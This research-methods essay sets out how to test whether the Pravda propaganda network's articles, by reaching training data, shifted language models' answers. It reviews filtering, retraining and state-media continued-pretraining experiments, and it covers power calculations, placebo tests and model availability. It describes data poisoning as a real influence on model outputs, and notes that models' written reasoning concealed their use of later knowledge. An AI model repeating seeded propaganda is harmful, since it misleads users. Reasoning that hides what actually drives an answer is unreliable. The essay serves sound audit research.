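Release dates set upper limits on the models' training cutoffs. Dolma appeared in February 2024, so the first OLMo's data ends by then. The label "1124" on OLMo 2's data suggests November 2024, and the labels on the Olmo 3 base models suggest October 2025 for the smaller model and November 2025 for the larger. The crawls must be older than these dates, and researchers can check how much older in the published data.

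For English-language Pravda articles, the first two OLMo generations can probably serve as "before" models, because Common Crawl still held very few of these articles in November 2024. Olmo 3 is a useful "after" model only if its crawls run well into 2025. Even then, they may not include Common Crawl's November 2025 release, in which DFRLab found far more of the articles. Researchers should search Dolma 3 for the network's domains before comparing the generations.

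The models also differ in other ways:

| | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest possible cutoff for the main data | November 2024 | October or November 2025 |
| Sizes in the main report | 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters | 7 and 32 billion parameters |
| Main pretraining data | OLMo 2 Mix | Dolma 3 Mix, with a new collection of academic PDFs |
| Selection of text | Earlier methods | New deduplication across the whole corpus, and more repetition of high-quality text |
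| Last stages before post-training | Specialised data | 100 billion tokens of specialised data, then 50 or 100 billion for handling long documents |

These changes could affect how often a model repeats propaganda. Stricter deduplication removes more of a network's copied articles, and repeating high-quality documents reduces the share of everything else. The specialised data in Olmo 3 deliberately includes instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning, so testing the base models doesn't fully exclude the effects of assistant-style training. *Dolma* reports that switching to a later release of the corpus, with no change to the model, significantly improved results on standard tests.

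The generations are still easier to compare than two versions of a commercial chatbot. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both come in 7 and 32 billion parameter versions, so researchers can compare models of the same size. They can also count how much ordinary reporting on a claim each corpus contains. For Olmo 3, the institute published the 9 trillion tokens it had available for pretraining and the roughly 6 trillion in its final mix, so researchers can see which campaign pages the selection removed. It also released checkpoints from each training stage, which researchers could use to check whether a false answer disappears during post-training.

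A model and a further-trained version of it can be a closer pair. DFM Decoder, for example, is the open model Comma trained on another 30 billion tokens, two-thirds of them Danish and one-third from Comma's original corpus. Both models share the same initial pretraining, so any difference between them must come from the extra stage. But this pair alone cannot show which part of the added text changed an answer, or whether further training on any text would have changed it. Barmina and colleagues also found that the extra stage only modestly reduced the model's word-for-word reproduction of long passages from Comma's original data. Further training on clean text may therefore leave much memorised propaganda in place.

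### TildeOpen, a model with propaganda filtered out

The Latvian company Tilde instead tried to remove the exposure when it built TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM*, the developers first used domain blacklists to exclude sites associated with propaganda, many of which had been blocked by authorities such as Latvia's media regulator.

They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted it into 200 groups with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur in the same documents. They then removed the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

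The filters may have missed some of the Pravda network's text. A blacklist only covers known sites, and the description doesn't list the blocked domains. In Waight and colleagues' Chinese data, most state text came from sites that a blacklist of government and news domains would have missed. Tilde's topic filter can catch copies on unlisted sites, but only in Russian, so a German or Polish copy of a Pravda article would remain.

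Some of TildeOpen's training data could not have contained the network's articles. One of its sources is CulturaX, whose newest dated component is a release numbered 23.01, and the first "pravda" site began publishing in June 2023. An unfiltered model trained on the same sources might therefore have had less exposure to those articles than one would expect from its release date.

The topic filter removed documents based on their subject rather than their accuracy, so it also removed reliable text, which must have included much independent Russian-language reporting on the war. TildeOpen might therefore repeat fewer false claims because its training data contained less about the war, or more because the data contained fewer rebuttals.

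Comparing TildeOpen with an unfiltered model would not isolate the effect of the filter, because the models would also differ in other ways. Tilde compared it with EuroLLM, ALIA and Gemma 2, which have between 22 and 40 billion parameters and different mixtures of languages. Models of this size are typically trained on 2 to 4.5 times as many tokens as TildeOpen was. On translated exam questions, TildeOpen scored 59.9%, while the best of the other three scored 69.3%. If TildeOpen repeated fewer Russian claims, the cause could be the filter or the model's weaker recall of facts in general. Tilde's training schedule is another possible cause. The last quarter of training gave the languages roughly equal shares, which reduced the influence of Russian at a stage when text often has a stronger effect on the model.

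To isolate the filter's effect, researchers would have to train a second TildeOpen without it. Training the first took about 1.5 million hours of GPU time (GPUs are the processors used for training). Researchers can study the effect of text with less computing by repeating a short part of a training run or by giving a finished model extra text.

### Removing text and retraining

Nadkarni and colleagues repeated parts of the training of the 1-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. They chose facts that the model had learned between two checkpoints, such as the capital of France. In the training text between those checkpoints, they replaced documents that mentioned both Paris and France with unrelated documents. They then retrained the model from the earlier checkpoint, keeping the rest of the text in the same order. For comparison, they also repeated the training on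 the original text.

Replacing 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents reduced the number of facts the models learned, but accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer for that type of fact. The models stopped learning the facts only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either term, which was 17% to 44% of the documents. Answers about other facts hardly changed, so the interventions had not simply damaged the models. In the reverse experiment, moving relevant documents earlier in training helped the models learn facts sooner, though still not all of them.

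For exam questions, the researchers used a keyword search to find relevant text and replaced 1,000 documents per question. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Test | Model size | Original text | Relevant documents replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1 billion | 89.8% | 76.0% |
| MMLU | 7 billion | 84.8% | 46.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 1 billion | 88.7% | 70.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 7 billion | 78.0% | 65.3% |
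| SciQ | 1 billion | 89.8% | 48.3% |
| SciQ | 7 billion | 80.6% | 50.6% |

The models still did much better than the 25–28% they would have scored by always choosing the most common answer. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the models had learned some answers from earlier text or by combining facts from several documents, and that the search had missed relevant documents. Similarly, a model retrained without the Pravda network's pages could still learn the same propaganda claims from RT.

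The "Original text" column shows how much chance can matter. The researchers had selected questions that the model answered correctly at that checkpoint, so a perfect repetition would have scored 100%. Repeated runs on the same data in the same order averaged 78% to 90%. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute the variation to how training spreads calculations across many GPUs, so they ran each version three to five times. An auditor of a commercial chatbot usually has only one trained model per version, and some differences between two versions may be due to chance in training. Chance matters less if answers in a finished model are more stable than facts a model has only just learned.

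Another of their experiments is closer to the effect of propaganda on attitudes. The models were better at linking a pronoun to a person when it matched the stereotype of the person's job, such as "he" for someone in a mostly male profession. The researchers reversed the gender of the pronouns in training documents that mentioned these professions, and the bias decreased. The documents didn't have to state the stereotype, and the pronouns didn't have to refer to the person with that job. A campaign might similarly change a model's tone towards Ukraine without teaching it any specific false claim.

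These experiments covered only 150 to 500 steps near the beginning of training, so they cannot show how much of the effect would remain in a finished model. A real campaign's text may also be scattered across the whole run, and testing the campaign's full effect would require repeating all of pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model at $2.75 million, based on 56 days with 1,024 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining, including the specialised stages, took 47 of those days, so a second base model would cost about $2.3 million at the same price. Repeating only the stage with specialised data, two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, would cost about $74,000 but could only test the effect of text in that stage.

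### Adding state media to a finished model

Waight and colleagues added text to Llama 2 13B, a finished base model with very little Chinese in its pretraining data. They continued its pretraining separately on three sets of Chinese documents:

| Added text | Matched to the scripted articles by |
|---|---|
| Newspaper articles scripted by the government | – |
| Other articles from state-controlled newspapers | Broad topic, year and length |
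| Ordinary web text from CulturaX, without detected state text | Length |

Each version received 64,000 training examples of up to 512 tokens, and the researchers saved a checkpoint after every 6,400. They gave every checkpoint the same post-training on about 6,700 mostly English example answers, then asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders and political system. For comparison, they used a Llama 2 model with the same post-training but no added Chinese text. GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to each question and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. Choosing the checkpoint's answer 50% of the time would mean no difference between the models.

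After 6,400 examples, or at most 3.3 million tokens, the model trained with scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Since this figure cannot exceed 100%, the first tenth of the text must have produced more than half of any shift present at the end. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by a smaller amount.

For example, the model without added text and the one trained on ordinary web text both answered yes to "Is China an autocracy?" The model trained on unscripted state media answered no and described the political system as a hybrid. The model trained on scripted articles also answered no and called China a democratic country. However, the 80% figure is the share of answers that were more favourable, even slightly, so it can include many small changes in tone.

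This experiment is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between two chatbot releases. The three versions began with the same weights and had the same amount of training, so the differences between them must come from the added text or from chance. The published margins of error cover only variation between questions, not variation between training runs. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because a replication with Llama 3.1 8B and a version of the experiment that adjusted fewer weights both led to the same conclusions.

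It is less clear which feature of the text mattered. Scripted articles are more political than ordinary web pages, so comparing those two sets can't separate the effect of subject from the effect of slant. The other newspaper articles cover similar subjects, but they also come from state media. None of the models trained on independent Chinese-language reporting about the same politics. The experiment therefore shows that scripted articles had a greater effect than the other two sets, but not how much of that effect any Chinese text about politics would have produced.

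The shift became smaller when the researchers translated the example answers used in post-training into Chinese. The added text also influenced answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles. An auditor who used Japanese answers as an unaffected comparison would therefore underestimate the effect.

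### What the audit of commercial models suggests

Waight and colleagues could not add or remove training data in commercial models, so they looked for signs of state media in the models' output. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web text. This is good evidence that the models' training data included state media or copies of it, but not that this material had changed the opinions in their output.

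To look for such a change, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English in November 2023. Nine research assistants compared each pair of answers in a single language, without knowing which answer was a translation. On 70 questions about China, they judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable 75.3% of the time on average. On 191 questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When language models judged answers from four commercial models to a similar set of questions about China, the figures ranged from 69% to 88%.

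The 75.3% compares answers in two languages, so it does not isolate the effect of propaganda. Both answers came from the same model, so differences in model version or size cannot explain the gap. The questions about other countries also make it unlikely that GPT-3.5 is simply more positive in Chinese. But Chinese and English texts about China differ in many ways besides state scripts. Ordinary Chinese writers may view their country more favourably, and censorship removes criticism. OpenAI may also have done less post-training in Chinese. In the Llama experiment, even ordinary Chinese web text made answers more favourable to the government.

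The researchers also tested 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. In countries with less press freedom, the models tended to favour the government more in the national language than in English. The pattern makes an explanation specific to China less likely, but it is still a correlation. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their studies could have other explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results taken together. Their case is stronger for state control in general, including censorship, than for scripted articles in particular.

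Even a strong effect of Chinese state media would not mean that the Pravda network can do the same in English, because the Chinese state can shape much of what people publish in Chinese, while the network's English articles compete with a vast amount of other text. Waight and colleagues expect such influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot, repeats the same wording and uses a language that is rare in training data and mostly confined to one country. The network meets the first two conditions, but English is the least suitable language for it. Its Welsh and Basque editions face less competition, although Russia does not control the other media in those languages.

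### How far the experiments apply to commercial chatbots

The models in these experiments have between 1 and 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models probably have. The direction in which this biases the results is unclear. Lesci and colleagues found that larger models memorise more, but in Graf and colleagues' training runs, instruction tuning removed more of the added preference from larger models.

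Llama 2 also received the state media late, after the rest of its pretraining and with only a short post-training stage to follow. Waight and colleagues point out that models tend to forget earlier text, so this design probably gave the added articles more influence than they would have had midway through a normal run. The added text was also more concentrated. One version trained only on scripted articles during the added training, whereas state text appeared in only 1.64% of CulturaX's Chinese documents. The researchers therefore present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism, not as an estimate of the effect on commercial models.

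Open corpora may also differ from the data that commercial developers use. Comma was trained on openly licensed text, which probably includes less news than a commercial model's training data. OpenAI and Anthropic can use their own crawlers, licensed material and filters that outsiders know little about. Finding thousands of Pravda articles in Dolma 3 would prove that they can pass the Allen Institute's filters. But neither finding them nor finding none would prove whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on them.

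## What would a convincing study need?

A study of the Pravda network has to detect a small change in the models' answers and rule out other causes. Before collecting any answers, researchers should publish the main test, the scoring method and the result that would count against an effect. Otherwise, with many languages and models to choose from, they could pick the combination that happens to show an effect.

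### Choosing the narratives

The seeded narratives should concern subjects older than the campaign, so that models trained before it could already have repeated them. A possible starting point is *EUvsDisinfo* (2024), a multilingual dataset of reliable and pro-Kremlin articles taken from the fact-checks of the EU project of the same name. It covers many topics and years. The researcher could list the claims the project debunked before June 2023 and search the Pravda network's articles for each one. Claims the network repeated often are candidates for the seeded group, and claims it ignored are candidates for comparison. The researcher should draw the seeded narratives at random from the candidates, because hand-picked examples tend to be the most striking.

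Each seeded narrative needs a comparison narrative on a similar topic, in the same language and with similar growth in coverage outside the campaign between the models' training cutoffs. The comparison should not be another version of the same story, since the campaign could affect that version too.

The before models should also repeat both groups about equally often, but matching on this rate can create a false effect. Suppose the before model repeats most comparison candidates 5% of the time and the seeded narratives 10% of the time. If a researcher asks about each candidate 20 times and keeps those with two false answers, many of them will have reached 10% by luck. Their rate will fall back towards 5% in the next test even if nothing has changed, and the campaign will appear to have had an effect. To avoid this, the researcher should choose the matches using one set of answers and calculate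 the effect from a new set.

A pool built from fact-checks also leaves out claims no fact-checker noticed, so the study should include a separate group of claims taken directly from the network's articles.

### Fixing the dates and choosing the models

The Pravda network started at different times in different languages. It launched sites for 19 EU countries in the week of 20–26 March 2024, according to *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU*, a report by EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers.

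| Languages | First "pravda" sites | Before models still available in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| German, French, Spanish, Polish, English | June 2023 | Few apart from old open models |
| Italian, Greek, Dutch, Danish and others | March 2024 | Llama 3.1, GPT-4o |
| Welsh, Basque, Catalan, Galician | December 2024 to January 2025 | The same two, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.1 |

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* lists cutoffs between June and September 2024 for the additional models in the last row. The researcher should check these dates with the developers and by measurement.

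The languages in which the network began publishing in March 2024 are the best choice for the main test. They still have usable "before" models, and the network has published in them for more than two years. The training data for the "after" models should run well into 2025 or later. The exact date depends on when the articles reached training data, so the researcher has to search Common Crawl separately for each language.

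That search must include the network's old addresses. DFRLab reports that the network moved to a single domain, news-pravda.com, in autumn 2024, with 63 subdomains covering 49 countries. A search of that domain alone would miss pages that crawlers collected from the earlier sites. The 37 English articles that DFRLab found in November 2024 date from just after the move, so Common Crawl may have held more of the network's English text than those articles.

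Researchers should compare models within each developer's family and use several families. They should include any released base models, since post-training can hide what a model learned. One name can also refer to several versions of a model. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found this kind of ambiguity in more than a fifth of them. It recommends recording the exact version and the date of access. For open models, researchers should also record the quantization, which is how much the weights are rounded to save memory.

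All models should answer the same questions through an API with web search off. Researchers should hide each model's identity from the people or programs that score the answers.

### How many narratives

The necessary number of narratives depends on how much the change from the before to the after model varies between them. Suppose the campaign raises repetition by five percentage points and the change per narrative has a standard deviation of 15 points. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect (the power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The standard formula is:

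narratives per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

= 2 × 7.84 × (15 ÷ 5)² ≈ 141

The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. The study therefore needs about 141 seeded and 141 comparison narratives. NewsGuard's Pravda audit used 15 false claims. With 15 narratives in each group, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 15 points or more.

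The standard deviation of 15 points is an assumption, and the researcher should estimate it in a pilot study. If it is 20 points, each group would need about 251 narratives. If it is 15 points but misdated models halve the measured effect to 2.5 points, each group would need about 565.

### Why repeated answers do not replace narratives

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that repeating a question reduces only the random variation between a model's answers to it, not the variation between questions. Asking one question 1,000 times is therefore no substitute for finding 1,000 narratives, though it is much easier.

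For a narrative that both models repeat at a rate *p*, with *K* answers from each model, the variance of the measured change is:

variance = true variation between narratives + 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *K*

Suppose *p* is about 10% and the true changes have a standard deviation of 12 points. The requirements for detecting a five-point effect are then:

| Answers per narrative from each model | Standard deviation of the measured change | Narratives needed per group (rounded) |
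|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 points | 1,220 |
| 10 | 18 points | 200 |
| 22 | 15 points | 140 |
| 100 | 13 points | 100 |
| Unlimited | 12 points | 90 |

The first few repetitions help a great deal, but a study needs at least about 90 narratives however many repetitions it uses. A thousand answers about biological laboratories measure the change for that story very precisely, but don't show how the models respond to other stories.

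Treating repeated answers as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, corrects for this by grouping answers to the same question. Translations of a question need to be grouped too. When Miller did this for a mathematics test with 250 questions in ten languages, the standard error for Anthropic's models was 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. An audit of 141 narratives in ten languages therefore has far fewer than 1,410 independent observations.

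Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, does not solve the problem either. Miller warns that it can turn variation between answers into variation between questions. At zero temperature, a model that repeats a claim 40% of the time may never repeat it, and one that repeats it 60% of the time may always do so. Anthropic also removed this setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. It is simpler to use the default temperature and ask each question more than once. Sentence probabilities from base models avoid the problem, because measuring them involves no random sampling.

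Testing many languages separately increases the risk of a chance finding. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is about 40%. The main test should therefore combine the languages that started in March 2024. For results by language, *evalci* offers standard corrections that cover every comparison.

### How many models

To show that the campaign changed models' answers, a researcher needs several models trained before the exposure date and several trained after it. A single later model might be unusual for other reasons, and testing it on even thousands of narratives cannot rule that out.

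A permutation test compares the difference-in-differences under the real before and after labels with its value under every other way of assigning those labels. With three before and three after models, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six to label "after". If the real labeling gives the largest value, the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, the smallest possible. With four models on each side, there are 70 labelings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014.

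These figures include only models with largely separate training. Models from one developer with the same cutoff, such as Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, may share much of their training data, so treating them as independent would overstate the evidence.

A more serious problem is that the test assumes all 20 arrangements would be equally likely to give the largest difference if the campaign had no effect, but the before models are always the older ones. Suppose the gap between seeded and comparison narratives grows by one point with every version for some unrelated reason, so the six models show gaps of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points. The average gap is 2 points for the before models and 5 for the after models. No other arrangement gives a difference as large as 3 points, so the test gives its lowest possible p-value even though the campaign had no effect.

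The researcher could instead look for a sudden break at the exposure date. However, a sequence of six models has only five places where a break could occur, so even if the largest break falls at the exposure date, the p-value is 0.2. Reaching 0.05 would take 21 successive versions. Including more developers gives more possible arrangements of the labels. With one before-and-after pair from each of five developers, there are 32 ways to assign the labels within pairs, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03. But if all the developers' models were changing in the same direction, this test could also mistake that trend for an effect of the campaign.

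The sites' different launch dates offer a better way to separate the campaign's effect from a general trend across versions. GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, before the Italian and Welsh sites started. GPT-5.1's ends in September 2024, after the Italian launch but before the Welsh one. If enough Italian text had reached training data by then, answers in Italian should change between these two models, while answers in Welsh should change only in a later model. A general trend would probably affect both languages at each step. The main weakness is that claims a model learns in one language can affect its answers in another.

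*Simulated Ignorance Fails* made a similar comparison for forecasts. On questions about events in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an average error (Brier score) of 0.136, and GPT-5.1 had 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data extended past those events, but GPT-5.1's did not. On questions new to both models, their errors were much closer, at 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.21 for GPT-5.1, so a general difference in ability is unlikely to explain the first gap.

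### Placebo dates and placebo narratives

A placebo test applies the same calculation where the campaign cannot have had an effect. The researcher could use a placebo date, pretending that the Italian site started in early 2023, and compare models trained up to 2022 with models trained up to late 2023. Neither group could have trained on the site's articles, so the estimate should be close to zero. A clear rise would mean that the seeded narratives were already becoming more common before the site started, and the main result would no longer be good evidence that the network influenced the models.

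Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran this check in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, which examined whether ChatGPT changed how people speak. They measured how often words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", occurred in podcasts. The average change in the words' growth was almost zero (0.0004 on their scale) at 28 false dates before ChatGPT could have had any influence, compared with 0.033 at the real launch. They had six years of monthly data from before the launch, but a family of language models may have only two or three versions before the exposure date.

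To test placebo narratives, the researcher repeatedly picks a random group of comparison narratives, treats it as if it had been seeded, and compares it with the rest. If one in five of these groups shows an effect as large as the real one, ordinary variation between narratives could explain the result. The researcher can also use this test to spot a result that depends on a few unusual comparison narratives.

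Neither placebo excludes a new event that affected only the seeded subjects after the campaign began.

### A dose-response test across languages

If the network's articles caused the change, the change should be larger where the network published more. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* describes how CheckFirst used the sites' web API to build a public dataset that updates every hour. CheckFirst's *Pravda dashboard* breaks the data down by domain, country, language, source and time of publication. The researcher can search the dataset for each narrative and count the articles published in each language up to the after model's training cutoff, and should then check how many of those articles reached Common Crawl.

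A simple model for each narrative in each language is:

change in repetition = narrative effect + language effect + *c* × log(1 + number of articles)

The narrative effect accounts for some stories being more plausible or more widely debunked than others. The language effect accounts for changes that affect a whole language, such as better post-training in Italian. The remaining relationship with the number of articles is *c*, which should be positive if the campaign worked.

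Suppose the network published one story 1,000 times in Italian and ten times in Dutch, and did the reverse with another story. If the models' repetition rises more in Italian for the first story and more in Dutch for the second, neither a general change in one language nor the popularity of one story can explain the pattern.

The Russian media that the network copies could still explain the result, so the researcher should count those outlets' own articles in each language and include the counts in the statistical model. The researcher should also repeat the test using the network's share of all text on the subject instead of its number of articles.

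### A synthetic control

Plain difference-in-differences gives every comparison narrative the same weight. A synthetic control instead chooses the weights so that the mix follows the seeded narratives as closely as possible before exposure. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. In this invented example, the mix is three-quarters narrative A and one-quarter narrative B:

| | Before model 1 | Before model 2 | Before model 3 | After model |
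|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison narrative A | 4% | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Comparison narrative B | 20% | 16% | 24% | 30% |
| Weighted mix | 8% | 10% | 9% | 12% |
| Seeded narratives | 8% | 10% | 9% | 15% |

The mix matches the seeded narratives exactly in all three before models, then rises to 12% while the seeded narratives rise to 15%, so the estimated effect is three points. Equal weights would give an effect of only 0.7 points, because the comparison narratives rose by about 5.3 points on average and the seeded ones by six. If the seeded narratives behave more like the mix than like the equally weighted average, the synthetic control removes an error caused by an unsuitable comparison group.

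But with only three models trained before the campaign and more than a hundred comparison narratives, some mix of the narratives will nearly always fit by chance. Yakura and colleagues warn that a good fit over a short period is a poor basis for predicting what would have happened later. The method is therefore only a secondary check, unless the researcher can find many more models from before the campaign.

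The comparison narratives in the mix must also be free of the campaign's influence. Yakura and colleagues excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to each word they studied, because a rise in "delve" could directly change the use of its synonyms. A study of the Pravda network would similarly leave out the claims most similar to the seeded ones, although these would otherwise be the best matches by topic. If leaving them out changes the result greatly, spillover is a possible reason.

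The researcher can judge whether the final gap is unusual by building a synthetic control for each comparison narrative. The smallest possible p-value is 1/101 (about 0.01) with 100 of these placebos and 1/11 (about 0.09) with ten.

### Why a newer model cannot stand in for an older one

If no suitable before model still exists, telling a newer one to ignore everything after a certain date is not a reliable substitute. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested this by giving nine models 477 forecasting questions and telling them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have predicted events covered by their training data no better than later events. Instead, it closed only 48% of the gap in performance. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, the subjects closest to the Pravda network's claims.

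The models' written reasoning did not reveal the problem. About 98% of it didn't mention later events, yet the forecasts were still too good. Models trained specifically to reason mentioned later events less often in their explanations but had a larger remaining gap.

Other experiments, in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), suggest why. Such instructions worked about 82.5% of the time when a question was directly about a later fact, but 19.2% of the time when the later fact only influenced the answer. For example, a model that knew nothing after 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it could not know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021. Models with stronger reasoning did better on these indirect questions, but still failed often.

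In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) improved the results by having models first restate the cutoff or recall relevant older facts. Even with the best prompt for each, three models still answered the indirect questions wrong 29% to 41% of the time.

Propaganda is likely to be an even harder case, because a campaign may make a model slightly more hostile to Ukraine without teaching it any date-specific fact that it could set aside. If an instruction removed only a third of a five-point effect, the simulated "before" model would keep 3.3 points, and the comparison would show a difference of only 1.7 points. The study would need about nine times as many narratives to detect that difference as to detect the full effect.

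### How long the older models remain available

The study therefore needs real older models, and commercial ones do not stay available for long. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI listed these shutdown dates:

| Model | API shutdown |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, o3 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 April 2027 |

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. But according to its deprecation list, it gave notice for GPT-4o only three months before the shutdown. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

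Anthropic has historically deprecated most models about a year after their release, and it gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring one. By November 2026 it had retired every model from Claude 1 to Opus 4.1 on its own API, and Sonnet 4.5 was due to follow on 30 November. The oldest model left after that will be Haiku 4.5, whose training data runs to July 2025. The network had started in every language in the table of launch dates by then, so Anthropic's own API will no longer offer a before model for any of them. Amazon and Google set separate retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, so a few may last longer there.

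Anthropic acknowledges that researchers who want to compare models lose access to them when they are retired. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models public again. Until then, it could run an outside researcher's questions on a stored model and publish the answers.

For languages in which the campaign started in March 2024, GPT-4o is one of the few commercial models still available that were trained before it began. Researchers who want to use GPT-4o have until 14 January 2027 to collect its answers, and they should ask it about several hundred candidate narratives in every language they might study. Llama 3.1 and other open models have no such deadline, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them. These open models should form the core of the study so that other researchers can repeat it.
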